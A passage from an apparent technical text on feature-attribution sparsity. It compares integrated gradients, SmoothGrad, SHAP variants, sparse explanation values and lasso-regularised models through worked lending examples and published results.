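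In image networks, much of the path may add little except noise. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tracked network outputs along the path for 100 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, the output was flat at first, then changed rapidly, then levelled off. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, also describe the informative gradients as lying in a narrow segment of the path, with later steps contributing mostly noise.

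### Zeros that mislead

A feature's gradient may be exactly zero because the model is saturated, meaning its output has levelled off at the input, like the score that stops rising with income. If we add two minor features to that score, making it $\min(x_1, 1) + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3$, the gradient at (2, 1, 1) is (0, 0.1, 0.1). Income gets a gradient of zero even though it accounts for 1 of the 1.2 points. Written with a ReLU, the income part is $1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1)$, whose only unit is off for this applicant. Sundararajan and colleagues report that saturation tends to concentrate gradients on irrelevant features in real networks.

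Saturation at a network's output shrinks every entry of the gradient by the same factor, so it doesn't change the Gini index. Many classifiers end with a sigmoid, which turns a total $z$ into a probability $s$ and multiplies the gradient by $s(1 - s)$. This factor is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%.

IG avoids the saturation problem, but it also produces misleading zeros. Like the Shapley value, it gives zero to any feature that equals its baseline value. If the baseline is a black image, a common choice for image networks, every black pixel gets zero. The gap at the top of a handwritten 4 helps distinguish it from a 9, but the gap is black in MNIST, so IG gives it no credit. These zeros raise the Gini index without making the model simpler.

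Averaging over many baselines removes most of them. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* introduces expected gradients, which average IG over baselines $x'$ drawn from the data distribution $D$:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

In practice, the analyst draws a baseline and a random point on the line between it and the input, computes the gradient at that point, and averages over many draws. Suppose a pixel is black (0) in the image but white (1) in 20% of the data, and its gradient is always 2. IG with a black baseline gives the pixel 0, while expected gradients give it (0 − 0.2) × 2 = −0.4. Expected gradients make the explanation more informative and denser. A pixel that is black in every image still gets 0, as does a feature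 that the network never uses. The unused feature's zero is exact in every draw, unlike in KernelSHAP.

DeepSHAP has much the same density for a different reason. It builds on an earlier method, DeepLIFT, which replaces the on/off mask of each unit with a slope between baseline and input. If a unit's total changes from $z'$ to $z$, the slope is

$$\frac{\max(0, z) - \max(0, z')}{z - z'}$$

In the two-unit example, the second unit's slope is (0 − 0.3)/(−0.3 − 0.3) = ½, so the unit still passes on half of its credit even though it is off at the input. With a single hidden layer, this slope equals the fraction of the line on which the unit is on, so DeepLIFT and IG agree. In deeper networks they can differ, and Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. DeepSHAP usually averages the result over many baselines,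 which fills in baseline zeros as expected gradients do. Chalasani and colleagues found virtually identical average Gini indices for IG and DeepSHAP for logistic regression on two tabular data sets.

### Noise in saliency maps

For images, researchers often display the gradient as a saliency map, where each pixel's brightness shows the size of its gradient. These maps usually look grainy, with bright specks scattered over the background. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes them as often dominated by noise. Researchers disagree about whether the grain comes from the network or from using gradients to explain the network.

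*SmoothGrad* (2017) attributes the graininess of gradient maps to derivatives that fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, so the gradient at a single point means little. It proposes adding random noise to the image many times and averaging the resulting maps. This smooths the map but doesn't remove features from it. Near the boundary where the two-unit network's second unit switches off, the average lies between (1.5, 1.0, −0.1) and (2.0, 0.6, −0.4), so all three entries are still non-zero.

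Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) attribute the fluctuations to what the network has learned, in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They trained networks that differed only in how rounded the corner of the ReLU was, and measured the average spatial frequency of the gradient maps. The frequency increased as the function approached the standard ReLU, on three image data sets, one of them at two resolutions. SmoothGrad averages the gradients after training, so it explains a smoother substitute for the network. Training a smoother network avoids that mismatch, but a smooth map can still give every pixel a nonzero attribution.

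Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, attribute the noise in saliency maps to irrelevant features that pass through the ReLUs because the network has not learned to filter them out. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixels. The trained network was about as accurate as before, but its gradients were clearly non-zero on the patch. They also compared attribution methods using the same patch in all images. IG and SmoothGrad gave the patch a substantial share of the attribution, while DeepLIFT gave it little.

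The experiment shows that a network can respond to pixels that carry no information about the class. Kim and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be "untruthful", but that is too strong a criticism of the gradient, because a non-zero gradient means that changing those pixels would change the network's score. The credit IG gives the patch also depends on the baseline. If the baselines were images with the same patch, $x_i - x'_i$ would be zero there and the patch would get no credit, even though the network still responded to it.

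Recent measurements put numbers on how spread out these maps are. Martino and Tschiatschek computed the Gini index of several methods' attributions on ImageNet. Across five networks (Inception-v3 and four versions of ResNet), the averages were as follows:

| Method | Gini index |
|---|---|
| IG | 0.61–0.62 |
| Expected gradients | 0.53–0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.51–0.55 |

A map would have an index of 0.62 if 38% of its entries shared the total equally and the rest were zero. In a 224 × 224 colour image, that would be about 57,000 non-zero entries. Expected gradients score lower than IG on all five networks, as we would expect if averaging over baselines fills in entries that a single baseline leaves small.

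Myana and colleagues report higher values for IG, between 0.65 and 0.75 on six networks. For ResNet-101, which both groups tested, they report 0.70, compared with Martino and Tschiatschek's 0.62. Myana and colleagues computed the index on the displayed map, after summing the colour channels, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

They also show that a concentrated map can be poor. A variant of IG called IDGI, which weights features by their squared gradients, had the highest Gini index on five of the six networks. But its maps overlapped least with the labelled objects on all six, because its attributions were concentrated in a few isolated spikes. The Gini index ignores position, so shuffling a map's pixels would not change its value.

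Myana and colleagues instead propose a method that gives each feature a weight proportional to $\exp(g_i^2/\tau)$ at every point on the path, where $g_i$ is the feature's gradient and $\tau$ is a constant, usually 3. On all six networks, its maps overlapped more with the objects and had a higher Gini index than IG's. But a feature with a gradient of zero still gets a weight proportional to $\exp(0) = 1$, and one with a gradient of 0.5 gets a weight only 9% larger. A feature whose first-layer weights are all zero therefore gets a share of the credit, whereas IG would give it exactly zero.

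## What long explanations cost the reader, and what shortening them can do

Dense attributions are a practical problem for people who have to act on them, such as operators who respond to security alerts. In *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) trained ensembles of decision trees to detect attacks on 5G mobile networks, using three data sets. They then explained 268 correct alerts with SHAP's version for tree models and with VoTE-XAI, which looks for an abductive explanation, a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the alert.

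| Data set | Features available | Features with a positive SHAP value | Features in one abductive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD | 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| MSA | 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| PFCP | 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 |

On the MSA data, an operator would have to read at least 59 numbers for every alert. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani counted only the features that pushed the model towards an alert, so this figure leaves out the negative attributions. Without those, the values don't add up to the prediction.

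VoTE-XAI starts with all the feature values and checks one feature at a time, discarding it if the remaining features still guarantee the alert. The result can depend on the order of removal, so a smaller set may exist, and a single alert can have many abductive explanations. On the two smaller data sets, the tool found hundreds per alert within nine seconds. On MSA, finding all of them for one type of attack took about 17 hours on average. An operator who reads one explanation learns a valid reason for the alert, but not the only one, and doesn't see how much each feature contributed.

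The two tools also differed on which features matter. In alerts about one kind of port scan, the total number of bytes transferred appeared in about 92% of the abductive explanations, but its average SHAP value was close to zero. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani count this against SHAP, but an abductive explanation has to hold for every possible value of the other features, including combinations that never occur on a real network. A feature can be necessary for that guarantee and still do little to move the prediction away from the average. Every feature that SHAP ranked near the top did appear in the abductive explanations.

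### Showing only the largest attributions

The simplest way to shorten an attribution is to show the $k$ largest entries and either omit the rest or add them together in a single bar. Suppose the lender's model uses 20 features and an applicant scores ten points above the baseline. The four largest attributions are 6, −4, 3 and 2. Of the other 16 features, ten have attributions of 0.9 each and six have attributions of −1 each.

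The attributions in a chart of the top four features add up to 7, not the full ten points. Adding a bar of +3 for "16 other features" restores the total but makes those features look minor. The bar is short only because most of their attributions cancel out. Their absolute values sum to 15, the same as for the top four.

The choice of $k$ is also arbitrary. To show five features instead of four, the analyst would have to pick one of six tied at −1. Exact ties are rare in real attributions, but a dense explanation has many entries of similar size, so a little sampling error or a slightly different baseline can change which ones are shown. The analyst could instead show as many features as it takes to cover, say, 80% of the sum of absolute values. This would take about 50 features in the earlier linear model with 100 equally variable features, where the top five accounted for only 14% of that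 sum.

Truncation works especially badly when one property takes up many columns. If the applicant's region occupies 50 columns and 49 of them have an attribution of −0.1, those 49 together lower the score by 4.9 points, but none of them reaches the top four. Adding up the attributions of each property's columns before truncating avoids this. But no truncation rule can show which features the model ignores, because a feature missing from one applicant's chart could be at the top of the next applicant's.

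### Experiments with readers

Experiments on whether shorter explanations help people in practice have had mixed results. The usual argument for them is that people can keep only a few things in mind, and *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites George Miller's 1956 estimate of about seven items. But Miller's limit concerns memory, and someone reading a chart on a screen can look at it again.

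In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. In the first, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups had the help of a linear model that used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, with its coefficients either shown or hidden. The fifth had no model. Everyone saw all eight properties of each apartment, and the two models made the same predictions after rounding, so the four groups with a model differed only in how it was presented.

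After ten practice apartments, participants with a model saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow the model significantly more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its coefficients, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

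The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the coefficients were less likely to correct this mistake. In the fourth experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note that these apartments were unusual, which suggests that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartments themselves. In the first two experiments, the group that saw eight coefficients did worst at guessing the model's predictions, following the model and estimating prices. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

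These experiments are evidence that people can understand what a short model will do better than what a long one will do, but not that they make better decisions with it. They also provide little evidence about truncation, because the two-feature model used only two features, and no participant was shown just the top two coefficients of an eight-feature model.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested attributions directly. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five data sets with 6 to 54 features each. For each case they saw the model's risk score and usually an explanation based on one of eight kinds of Shapley value, which differed in how they filled in absent features. They then decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

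None of the eight variants significantly improved accuracy over having no explanation. Several raised confidence, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues regard as a danger because people became surer of decisions that were no better. The table shows five of the variants, from most to least sparse.

| How absent features are filled in | Average sparsity rank (lower is sparser) | Odds of "clear" | Odds of higher confidence |
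|---|---|---|---|
| From cases with model scores in a chosen range | 2.15 | 0.68 | 1.30 |
| With zeros | 3.97 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Each from its own distribution, independently | 4.98 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Uniformly from a range of values | 5.25 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| From their distribution given the present features | 5.68 | 1.23 | 1.58 |

The odds for clarity are relative to the average explanation, and those for confidence are relative to no explanation. Participants rated the two sparsest variants as more confusing than average, but this doesn't show that sparsity caused the confusion. The sparsest variant was also the most sensitive to small changes in the input, and it compares a case with an unusual group of other cases, which may be hard to interpret.

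Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also report that sparser explanations went with lower confidence, but the direction of this result is uncertain. They measure sparsity with the L1/L2 ratio, which is lower for sparser attributions, so a negative coefficient on the ratio itself would mean that sparser explanations went with *higher* confidence. Their reading is correct only if they reversed the ratio's sign before running the regression, which they don't mention doing. The averages for the eight variants don't show which direction is right, because the least sparse variant had the highest odds for confidence and the second least sparse had the lowest.

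More importantly, the interface always showed the four features with the largest absolute attributions. A sparser attribution made the drop between the bars steeper but didn't reduce the number of bars. The study is therefore good evidence that a sparsity score doesn't predict whether people find an explanation useful, but it doesn't show whether four features are better than forty.

*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) introduces ExpO, a training penalty that makes a simple local approximation match the model more closely. In another user study, reported in that paper, participants needed 8.00 steps on average to complete a task using explanations of the ExpO model, compared with 11.45 for an ordinarily trained one (p = 0.001). They also found the ExpO model's explanations more useful. This suggests that changing the model can help readers, but not that sparsity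 does, because *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) reports that ExpO's explanations were not sparse in its tests.

### Sparse surrogates in LIME and KernelSHAP

Several methods produce short explanations without changing the model. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple linear model, called a surrogate, to the original model's predictions. It creates many altered versions of the input, collects the predictions for them, and gives more weight to versions that keep more of the original values. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation. KernelSHAP does much the same with its own weights and a completeness constraint. An L1 penalty can make either surrogate sparse:

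$$\min_{\phi}\; \sum_{S} w_S\Big(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\phi_j|$$

A larger $\lambda$ sets more of the surrogate's coefficients to zero. But the original model still uses those features, and the next applicant's surrogate may include them.

Jialai She (2025), in *Beyond Additivity*, raises three objections to this penalty. It shrinks the coefficients it keeps, gives no direct control over how many it keeps, and often selects the wrong features when features are correlated. The last objection is weaker here than in ordinary regression. The surrogate's variables record only whether each feature is present, and the method chooses which features are present together, so a correlation between income and savings in the data doesn't carry over to these variables.

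The SHAP software avoids the shrinkage by using the lasso only to choose the features. It then fits the regression again without the penalty, using the chosen features and still requiring completeness. The omitted features' credit has to go somewhere, and we can work out where. Let $\phi^*$ be the exact Shapley values. If the regression covers all subsets, any other attribution that satisfies completeness increases the weighted squared error by an amount proportional to

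$$\sum_j (\phi_j - \phi^*_j)^2$$

With the omitted entries fixed at zero, the error is smallest when the $k$ remaining features share the omitted total equally:

$$\phi_j = \phi^*_j + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \text{ omitted}} \phi^*_i$$

In the example with 20 features, the attributions of the 16 omitted ones total +3. If the lasso selects the top four, each gains 0.75, so their attributions change from (6, −4, 3, 2) to (6.75, −3.25, 3.75, 2.75). These add up to ten, as completeness requires. But the number for income now includes credit for features unrelated to income, and the feature that lowered the score appears to have lowered it by less than it did. A chart with a separate bar for the other features would be more accurate. LIME doesn't have this problem because it doesn't require completeness, but its coefficients then don't account for the whole difference from the baseline.

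### Comparing an applicant with similar ones

Neighbourhood SHAP shortens explanations by changing the baseline. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, weight each baseline case by its similarity to the input. With $D$ for the distance between them, the weight is

$$\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$$

The analyst chooses the bandwidth $\sigma$. A very large bandwidth gives ordinary SHAP values, and as the bandwidth approaches zero, so do all the attributions.

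In one example, a model predicts daily bike rentals. On a hot day, ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive attribution, while Neighbourhood SHAP with a small bandwidth gave it a negative one. Both make sense, because warmer days generally have more rentals, but among days about as hot as this one, slightly warmer days had slightly fewer. For images of handwritten digits, Neighbourhood SHAP concentrated the attribution around the pen strokes, while DeepSHAP's maps were blurrier and less sparse.

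The sparsity comes from features that make no difference among similar cases. For example, the earlier model checks only whether income is above $20,000. For an applicant who earns $60,000, Neighbourhood SHAP gives almost no weight to baseline applicants below the threshold, so income's attribution is close to zero, but usually not exactly zero.

For a linear model, there may be no gain in sparsity at all. If the features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of feature $i$ in the neighbourhood is $2x_i/(\sigma^2 + 2)$. Its attribution is then

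$$\phi_i = \beta_i\left(x_i - \frac{2x_i}{\sigma^2+2}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 2}\,\beta_i x_i$$

With $\sigma = 1$, every attribution is a third of its ordinary value, but the Gini index, the L1/L2 ratio and the number of non-zero entries are unchanged.

Neighbourhood SHAP keeps the Shapley axioms, including completeness, but its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for similar cases. This can leave out what an applicant wants to know. If a lender turned down someone with a low income, and also turned down most people with similar incomes, income may get only a small attribution. The method makes the hybrid inputs more realistic, which protects against models built to fool KernelSHAP, but the analyst has to choose a bandwidth and a distance measure, and the estimates become less stable where there are few similar cases. Ghalebikesabi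 and colleagues recommend plotting the attributions over a range of bandwidths, which is informative but makes the explanation longer again.

### Limiting the number of important features

Jialai She proposes a method for global importance, which describes a whole model instead of a single prediction. Here $\nu(S)$ measures how well the model performs with only the features in $S$, relative to its performance with none. Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression (SISR) fits one importance value $\gamma_j$ per feature, together with an increasing function $T$ that rescales the performance measure:

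$$\min_{T,\,\gamma}\; \sum_S w_S\Big(T(\nu(S)) - \sum_{j \in S}\gamma_j\Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to at most } s \text{ non-zero } \gamma_j \text{ and } \sum_j \gamma_j^2 = 1$$

The limit on the number of non-zero values is called an L0 constraint. Unlike an L1 penalty, it lets the analyst set the explanation's length directly and doesn't shrink the values that remain. The algorithm alternates between fitting the best increasing function for the current importance values and updating those values, keeping the $s$ largest in absolute value and setting the rest to zero.

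In simulations with three relevant features among 10 to 25, SISR selected all three in every run when there was little noise. At the highest noise level, it selected 81% of them with 10 features and 62% with 25. Deciding which features are relevant in real data is a larger problem. In a prostate cancer data set with eight features, ordinary Shapley importance ranked seminal vesicle invasion third, with more than 10% of the total, while SISR assigned it almost nothing. The paper supports SISR's result with the feature's p-value, which is as large as 0.6 in a regression on all eight. But that p-value measures what the feature adds once the other seven are known. Ordinary Shapley importance also includes information that the feature shares with the others, so the two measures can disagree without either being wrong.

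SISR's values are on a transformed scale, so they no longer divide up the model's performance in its original units. They also don't explain why a lender turned down a particular applicant. A zero means that the feature was left out of the explanation, but the model may still use it for every prediction. The full method needs a performance value for every subset of features, which is about 33 million values for 25 features. For a credit data set with 20 features, the paper used a sample of 1,000 subsets instead.

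### The fewest changes that flip a decision

Sun and colleagues argue that a model can have short explanations without being sparse. A bank might turn down a large loan application because the applicant has no credit history, whatever the other features are. One feature is then enough to explain the decision, even if the model uses a hundred. People care about the decision made about them, so Sun and colleagues propose measuring the length of each explanation instead of the size of the model.

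The Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) compares a case with a reference, such as a typical applicant from the group that got the opposite decision. SEV− is the smallest number of features that must change to the reference's values to flip the decision. SEV+ starts from the reference and is the smallest number of features that must change to the case's values to produce the case's decision.

Suppose a lender uses a linear model and rejects applicants who score below 60. A typical approved applicant scores 70 and a rejected applicant scores 57. Relative to the approved applicant, the full attribution has 12 entries: −5 for income, −3 for savings and −0.5 for each of ten other features. Changing only the rejected applicant's income to the approved applicant's value raises the score to 62, so SEV− is 1. Starting instead from the approved applicant, changing income and savings to the rejected applicant's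 values lowers the score only to 62. It takes five more features to bring the score below 60, so SEV+ is 7.

SEV− is short here because the applicant is only three points below the threshold, and it has to account for only those three. The attribution has to account for all 13 points between the applicant and the reference.

Sun and colleagues found low SEVs for ordinary models on several real data sets. On German Credit, which has 20 features, they trained logistic regression with an L2 penalty, a neural network and boosted trees, all of which could use every feature. SEV+ averaged between 1.00 and 1.10, and SEV− between 1.58 and 1.74. Values were higher on some other data sets. On MIMIC-III, which records 14 features of intensive-care patients, SEV+ averaged between 4.3 and 5.3. On FICO's home-loan data, SEV− was between 2.8 and 3.6 for the same kinds of model.

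These lists are much shorter than the abductive explanations of the 5G alerts, partly because SEV guarantees less. SEV+ keeps the remaining features at one reference, whereas an abductive explanation must hold for every value those features could take.

SEV also gives shorter lists of features than following a SHAP ranking. Sun and colleagues tested boosted trees on COMPAS, a seven-feature data set about reoffending, by changing features to their reference values in order of SHAP importance until the prediction flipped. They had to change about half of the features on average, while the average SEV− was 1.13. So the features SHAP ranks highest are not always the ones that would change the decision most easily.

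However, SEV doesn't measure how much a feature contributed, and it applies only to classifications. There is often more than one shortest list. In one of Sun and colleagues' loan examples, a high-risk applicant could become low-risk with a smaller loan and either a bachelor's degree or a mortgage instead of rented housing. Some lists are also useless as advice because they require changing age or gender. When the researchers ruled out those changes in a linear model on COMPAS, 34% of the positive predictions could no longer be flipped.

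The reference matters as much for SEV as the baseline does for Shapley values. In the lending example, if the typical approved applicant had the same income as the rejected one, changing income to match would achieve nothing. *Improving Decision Sparsity* clusters the cases with the opposite decision and takes the reference from a cluster near the applicant, which makes the proposed changes smaller and often more realistic. The paper also tries moving the reference slightly further from the decision threshold, which sometimes shortens the explanations substantially. An analyst can therefore get a shorter explanation for the same model and applicant just by adjusting the reference.

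SEV can also become a training objective. Sun and colleagues add a term to the loss for the $n^+$ cases with a positive prediction. With $g$ for the predicted probability, $\tilde{x}$ for the reference and 0.5 as the threshold, it is

$$\frac{1}{n^+}\sum_{i=1}^{n^+} \max\Big(\min_j\; g\big(x_i \text{ with feature } j \text{ set to } \tilde{x}_j\big),\; 0.5\Big)$$

The term is smallest when changing a single feature is enough to flip each positive prediction. The loss of accuracy depends on the data, though Sun and colleagues describe it as negligible. For linear models on the FICO data, the average SEV− fell from 2.76 to 1.14 and test accuracy fell from 71% to 68%. On a data set about diabetes patients, SEV− fell from 1.53 to 1.00 and accuracy from 62% to 56%.

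Their clearest evidence that a model need not be sparse comes from logistic regression on Adult, a census data set about income with 107 columns after encoding:

| Training method | Coefficients equal to zero | Average SEV+ |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 87.9% | 1.95 |
| L2 penalty | 0.09% | 2.30 |
| Training for low SEV+ | 0% | 1.00 |

The model trained for low SEV+ had the shortest explanations by this measure, but it had no zero coefficients, so its Shapley values are as dense as those of any other such linear model. A decision that can be explained with one feature in terms of SEV+ can have 107 entries in its attribution.

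## How an L1 penalty on the model produces zeros in the explanation

The L1 penalty removed all but about 13 of the 107 columns from Sun and colleagues' model of the Adult data. The model's gradients, IG values and interventional Shapley values therefore have at most about 13 non-zero entries for any person, without anyone having to shorten the explanation afterwards.

### Why the absolute value gives exact zeros

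The lasso is linear regression with an L1 penalty. For $n$ training examples with inputs $x^{(m)}$ and targets $y^{(m)}$, Bach, Jenatton and colleagues (2011), in *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties*, write its objective as

$$\min_w\; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\big(y^{(m)} - w^\top x^{(m)}\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|w_j|$$

The formula needs no intercept if the developer first subtracts the mean from every feature and from the target. Ridge regression has the same error term but penalises the squared weights, with $\tfrac12\lambda\sum_j w_j^2$, as weight decay does in a neural network.

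Consider a feature whose weight is currently zero. Let $r_j$ be its association with the residuals, the part of the target that the model doesn't yet predict:

$$r_j = \frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{n} x_j^{(m)}\big(y^{(m)} - w^\top x^{(m)}\big)$$

Moving the weight a small distance $\varepsilon$ away from zero, in the direction of $r_j$, lowers the error term by about $|r_j|\varepsilon$. Under the lasso it also adds $\lambda\varepsilon$ to the penalty, so the move reduces the total loss only if $|r_j|$ is greater than $\lambda$. Under ridge it adds only $\tfrac12\lambda\varepsilon^2$. With $r_j = 0.3$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the error falls by about 0.003. The lasso penalty rises by 0.005, which is more than the error falls, but the ridge penalty rises by only 0.000025. Ridge therefore gives a non-zero weight to any feature with a non-zero $r_j$, however small.

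The difference comes from the corner in $|w|$ at zero, where the slope jumps from −1 to +1. The slope of $w^2$ is zero there, so a squared penalty does not hold the weight at zero. Because the lasso objective is convex, any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. Weights therefore solve the lasso exactly when $|r_j| \le \lambda$ for every zero weight and $r_j = \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$ for every other weight. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives the same condition in terms of residual correlations. All the features that stay in the model have correlations of equal magnitude with the residual, the part of the target the model fails to predict.

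Bach and colleagues also explain the zeros geometrically. Minimising the error plus a penalty is equivalent to minimising the error within a limit on the size of the weights. With two features, the L1 limit $|w_1| + |w_2| \le t$ is a diamond with its corners on the axes. The point in the diamond with the lowest error is often a corner, where one weight is zero. The ridge limit is a disc with no corners, so its lowest-error point lies on an axis only by coincidence.

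### Five coefficients under the lasso and ridge

If the features are standardised (rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and uncorrelated in the training data, each weight can be solved for separately. Let $c_j$ be the coefficient that ordinary least squares would give feature $j$. The lasso then minimises $\tfrac12(w_j - c_j)^2 + \lambda|w_j|$ for each feature. For a positive weight, setting the derivative to zero gives $w_j = c_j - \lambda$, which is positive only if $c_j > \lambda$. The negative case mirrors it, and in between the best weight is zero:

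$$w_j = \mathrm{sign}(c_j)\,\max(|c_j| - \lambda,\; 0)$$

This rule is called soft-thresholding. The ridge solution is $w_j = c_j/(1 + \lambda)$. Suppose a lender fits a model to five such features, with coefficients in points per standard deviation, and sets $\lambda = 0.5$ for both penalties.

| Feature | Least squares | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Savings | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
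| Years in job | 0.4 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Debts | −0.3 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Age of oldest account | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |

In a linear model, a feature's interventional Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from its mean. For an applicant one standard deviation above the mean on every feature, the attributions therefore equal the coefficients. The lasso model's explanation has two bars, 2.5 for income and 0.7 for savings, which add up to the model's score of 3.2 points above average. The ridge model's explanation has five bars, which add up to 2.93.

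Ridge multiplies every coefficient in this example by two thirds, so the Gini index stays at its least-squares value of 0.54. The lasso raises it to 0.71. As $\lambda$ increases, the lasso drops the account's age at $\lambda = 0.1$, debts at 0.3, years in the job at 0.4 and savings at 1.2. At 3.0 no features are left. With correlated features these thresholds shift, because each $r_j$ then depends on which other features are in the model.

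Soft-thresholding also removes most pure noise features. Suppose there are 100 like the one in the earlier example, whose chance association with the label was typically about 0.03. If they are nearly uncorrelated with one another, a lasso would keep about 34 of them with $\lambda = 0.03$, about six with $\lambda = 0.06$, and usually none with $\lambda = 0.1$. But $\lambda = 0.1$ would also remove a useful feature whose association was 0.08.

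The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the features and of the objective. Recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars makes its coefficient, and therefore its penalty, a thousand times smaller, so developers usually standardise the features first. Formulas also scale the error term differently, so copying $\lambda$ from one program to another can change the number of nonzero coefficients. In *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012), for example, the scaling makes the threshold $\lambda/2$.

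### From a zero weight to a zero attribution

If $w_i = 0$, the model never uses feature $i$, so the dummy axiom applies. The feature's gradient is zero everywhere, and so is IG, which averages that gradient. The interventional Shapley value is zero because each of its terms is a weighted difference between two equal predictions.

The argument holds for every input and every baseline, and so for averages over many baselines. It requires only that the model doesn't use the feature, so it also applies to nonlinear models. It fails for conditional Shapley values. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that these can credit an unused feature if it is correlated with one the model uses.

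A model that uses $k$ features therefore never needs more than $k$ bars, and the bars for all applicants come from the same $k$ features, which truncation couldn't guarantee. Some applicants need fewer bars. For example, someone with exactly average savings has only one under the lender's lasso model.

Shapley values are also faster to compute when the unused features are known, because an analyst can remove those features first without changing the values of the others. If a model uses 12 of its 100 inputs, there are 4,096 subsets to evaluate instead of about $10^{30}$. Exact values are then feasible to compute, which eliminates the sampling error that gave unused features nonzero values in KernelSHAP. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) builds this reduction into a neural network made of small modules. Each module depends on only a few inputs, usually two to four,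 and sets the Shapley values of all other inputs to zero without calculating them.

A property that takes up several columns disappears from the explanation only if all of its columns have zero weights. Suppose the lasso keeps seven of the 50 columns for an applicant's region. Every applicant then still gets seven bars for region, including those from the other 43 regions. Bach and colleagues describe a penalty for such cases, the group lasso. It penalises the length of each group's weight vector:

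$$\lambda\sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{j \in g} w_j^2}$$

The group lasso penalty has a corner where all the weights in a group are zero, so it can remove the region feature altogether. If region stays, the group lasso usually keeps all 50 of its columns, because it doesn't make the weights within a group sparse.

### Logistic regression

Many lenders would predict a probability of default instead of a score. Logistic regression does this by passing the weighted sum through a sigmoid, and the L1 penalty works on its weights in the same way. Chalasani and colleagues derive an exact formula for IG in all models of the form $F(x) = A(w^\top x)$, where $A$ is a differentiable function such as the sigmoid:

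$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \big[F(x) - F(x')\big]\,\frac{w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)}{\sum_j w_j\,(x_j - x'_j)}$$

The gradient for feature $i$ is $w_i$ times the slope of $A$. That slope is the same for every feature, so its average along the line is a factor common to all the attributions, and completeness fixes its value. IG therefore divides the change in the prediction in proportion to each feature's contribution to the weighted sum. A feature with zero weight gets zero attribution. Sparsity measures that ignore scale, such as the Gini index, have the same value whether IG explains the probability or the weighted sum.

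An applicant one standard deviation above the mean on every feature has a weighted sum of 3.2, using the lasso weights from the table and no intercept. The predicted probability of repaying the loan rises from 50% at the baseline, where every feature is at its mean, to 96.1%. IG attributes 36.0 of these 46.1 percentage points to income and 10.1 to savings. The Shapley values for the same baseline are almost the same, at 35.8 and 10.2. Both methods give the other three features zero.

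### Additive models

Straight lines are a poor fit for many features. A generalised additive model replaces each of them with a curve, called a component function:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{p} f_j(x_j)$$

Adding feature $j$ to any subset of present features changes the expected prediction by the same amount, as in a linear model. The interventional Shapley value is therefore the component function minus its average over the baseline distribution:

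$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X_j)\big]$$

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that this holds however strongly the features depend on each other. Suppose the income curve gives 0 points up to $20,000, climbs to 8 points at $60,000 and then stays flat, with an average of 5 points over all applicants. An applicant who earns $60,000 or $90,000 gets +3 for income, and one who earns $20,000 gets −5. Training has to make a feature's whole curve flat to remove it from everyone's explanation.

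The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is an additive model that learns its curves from many small decision trees and usually adds some terms for pairs of features. Training cycles through the features one at a time, so each feature, useful or not, gets at least one term.

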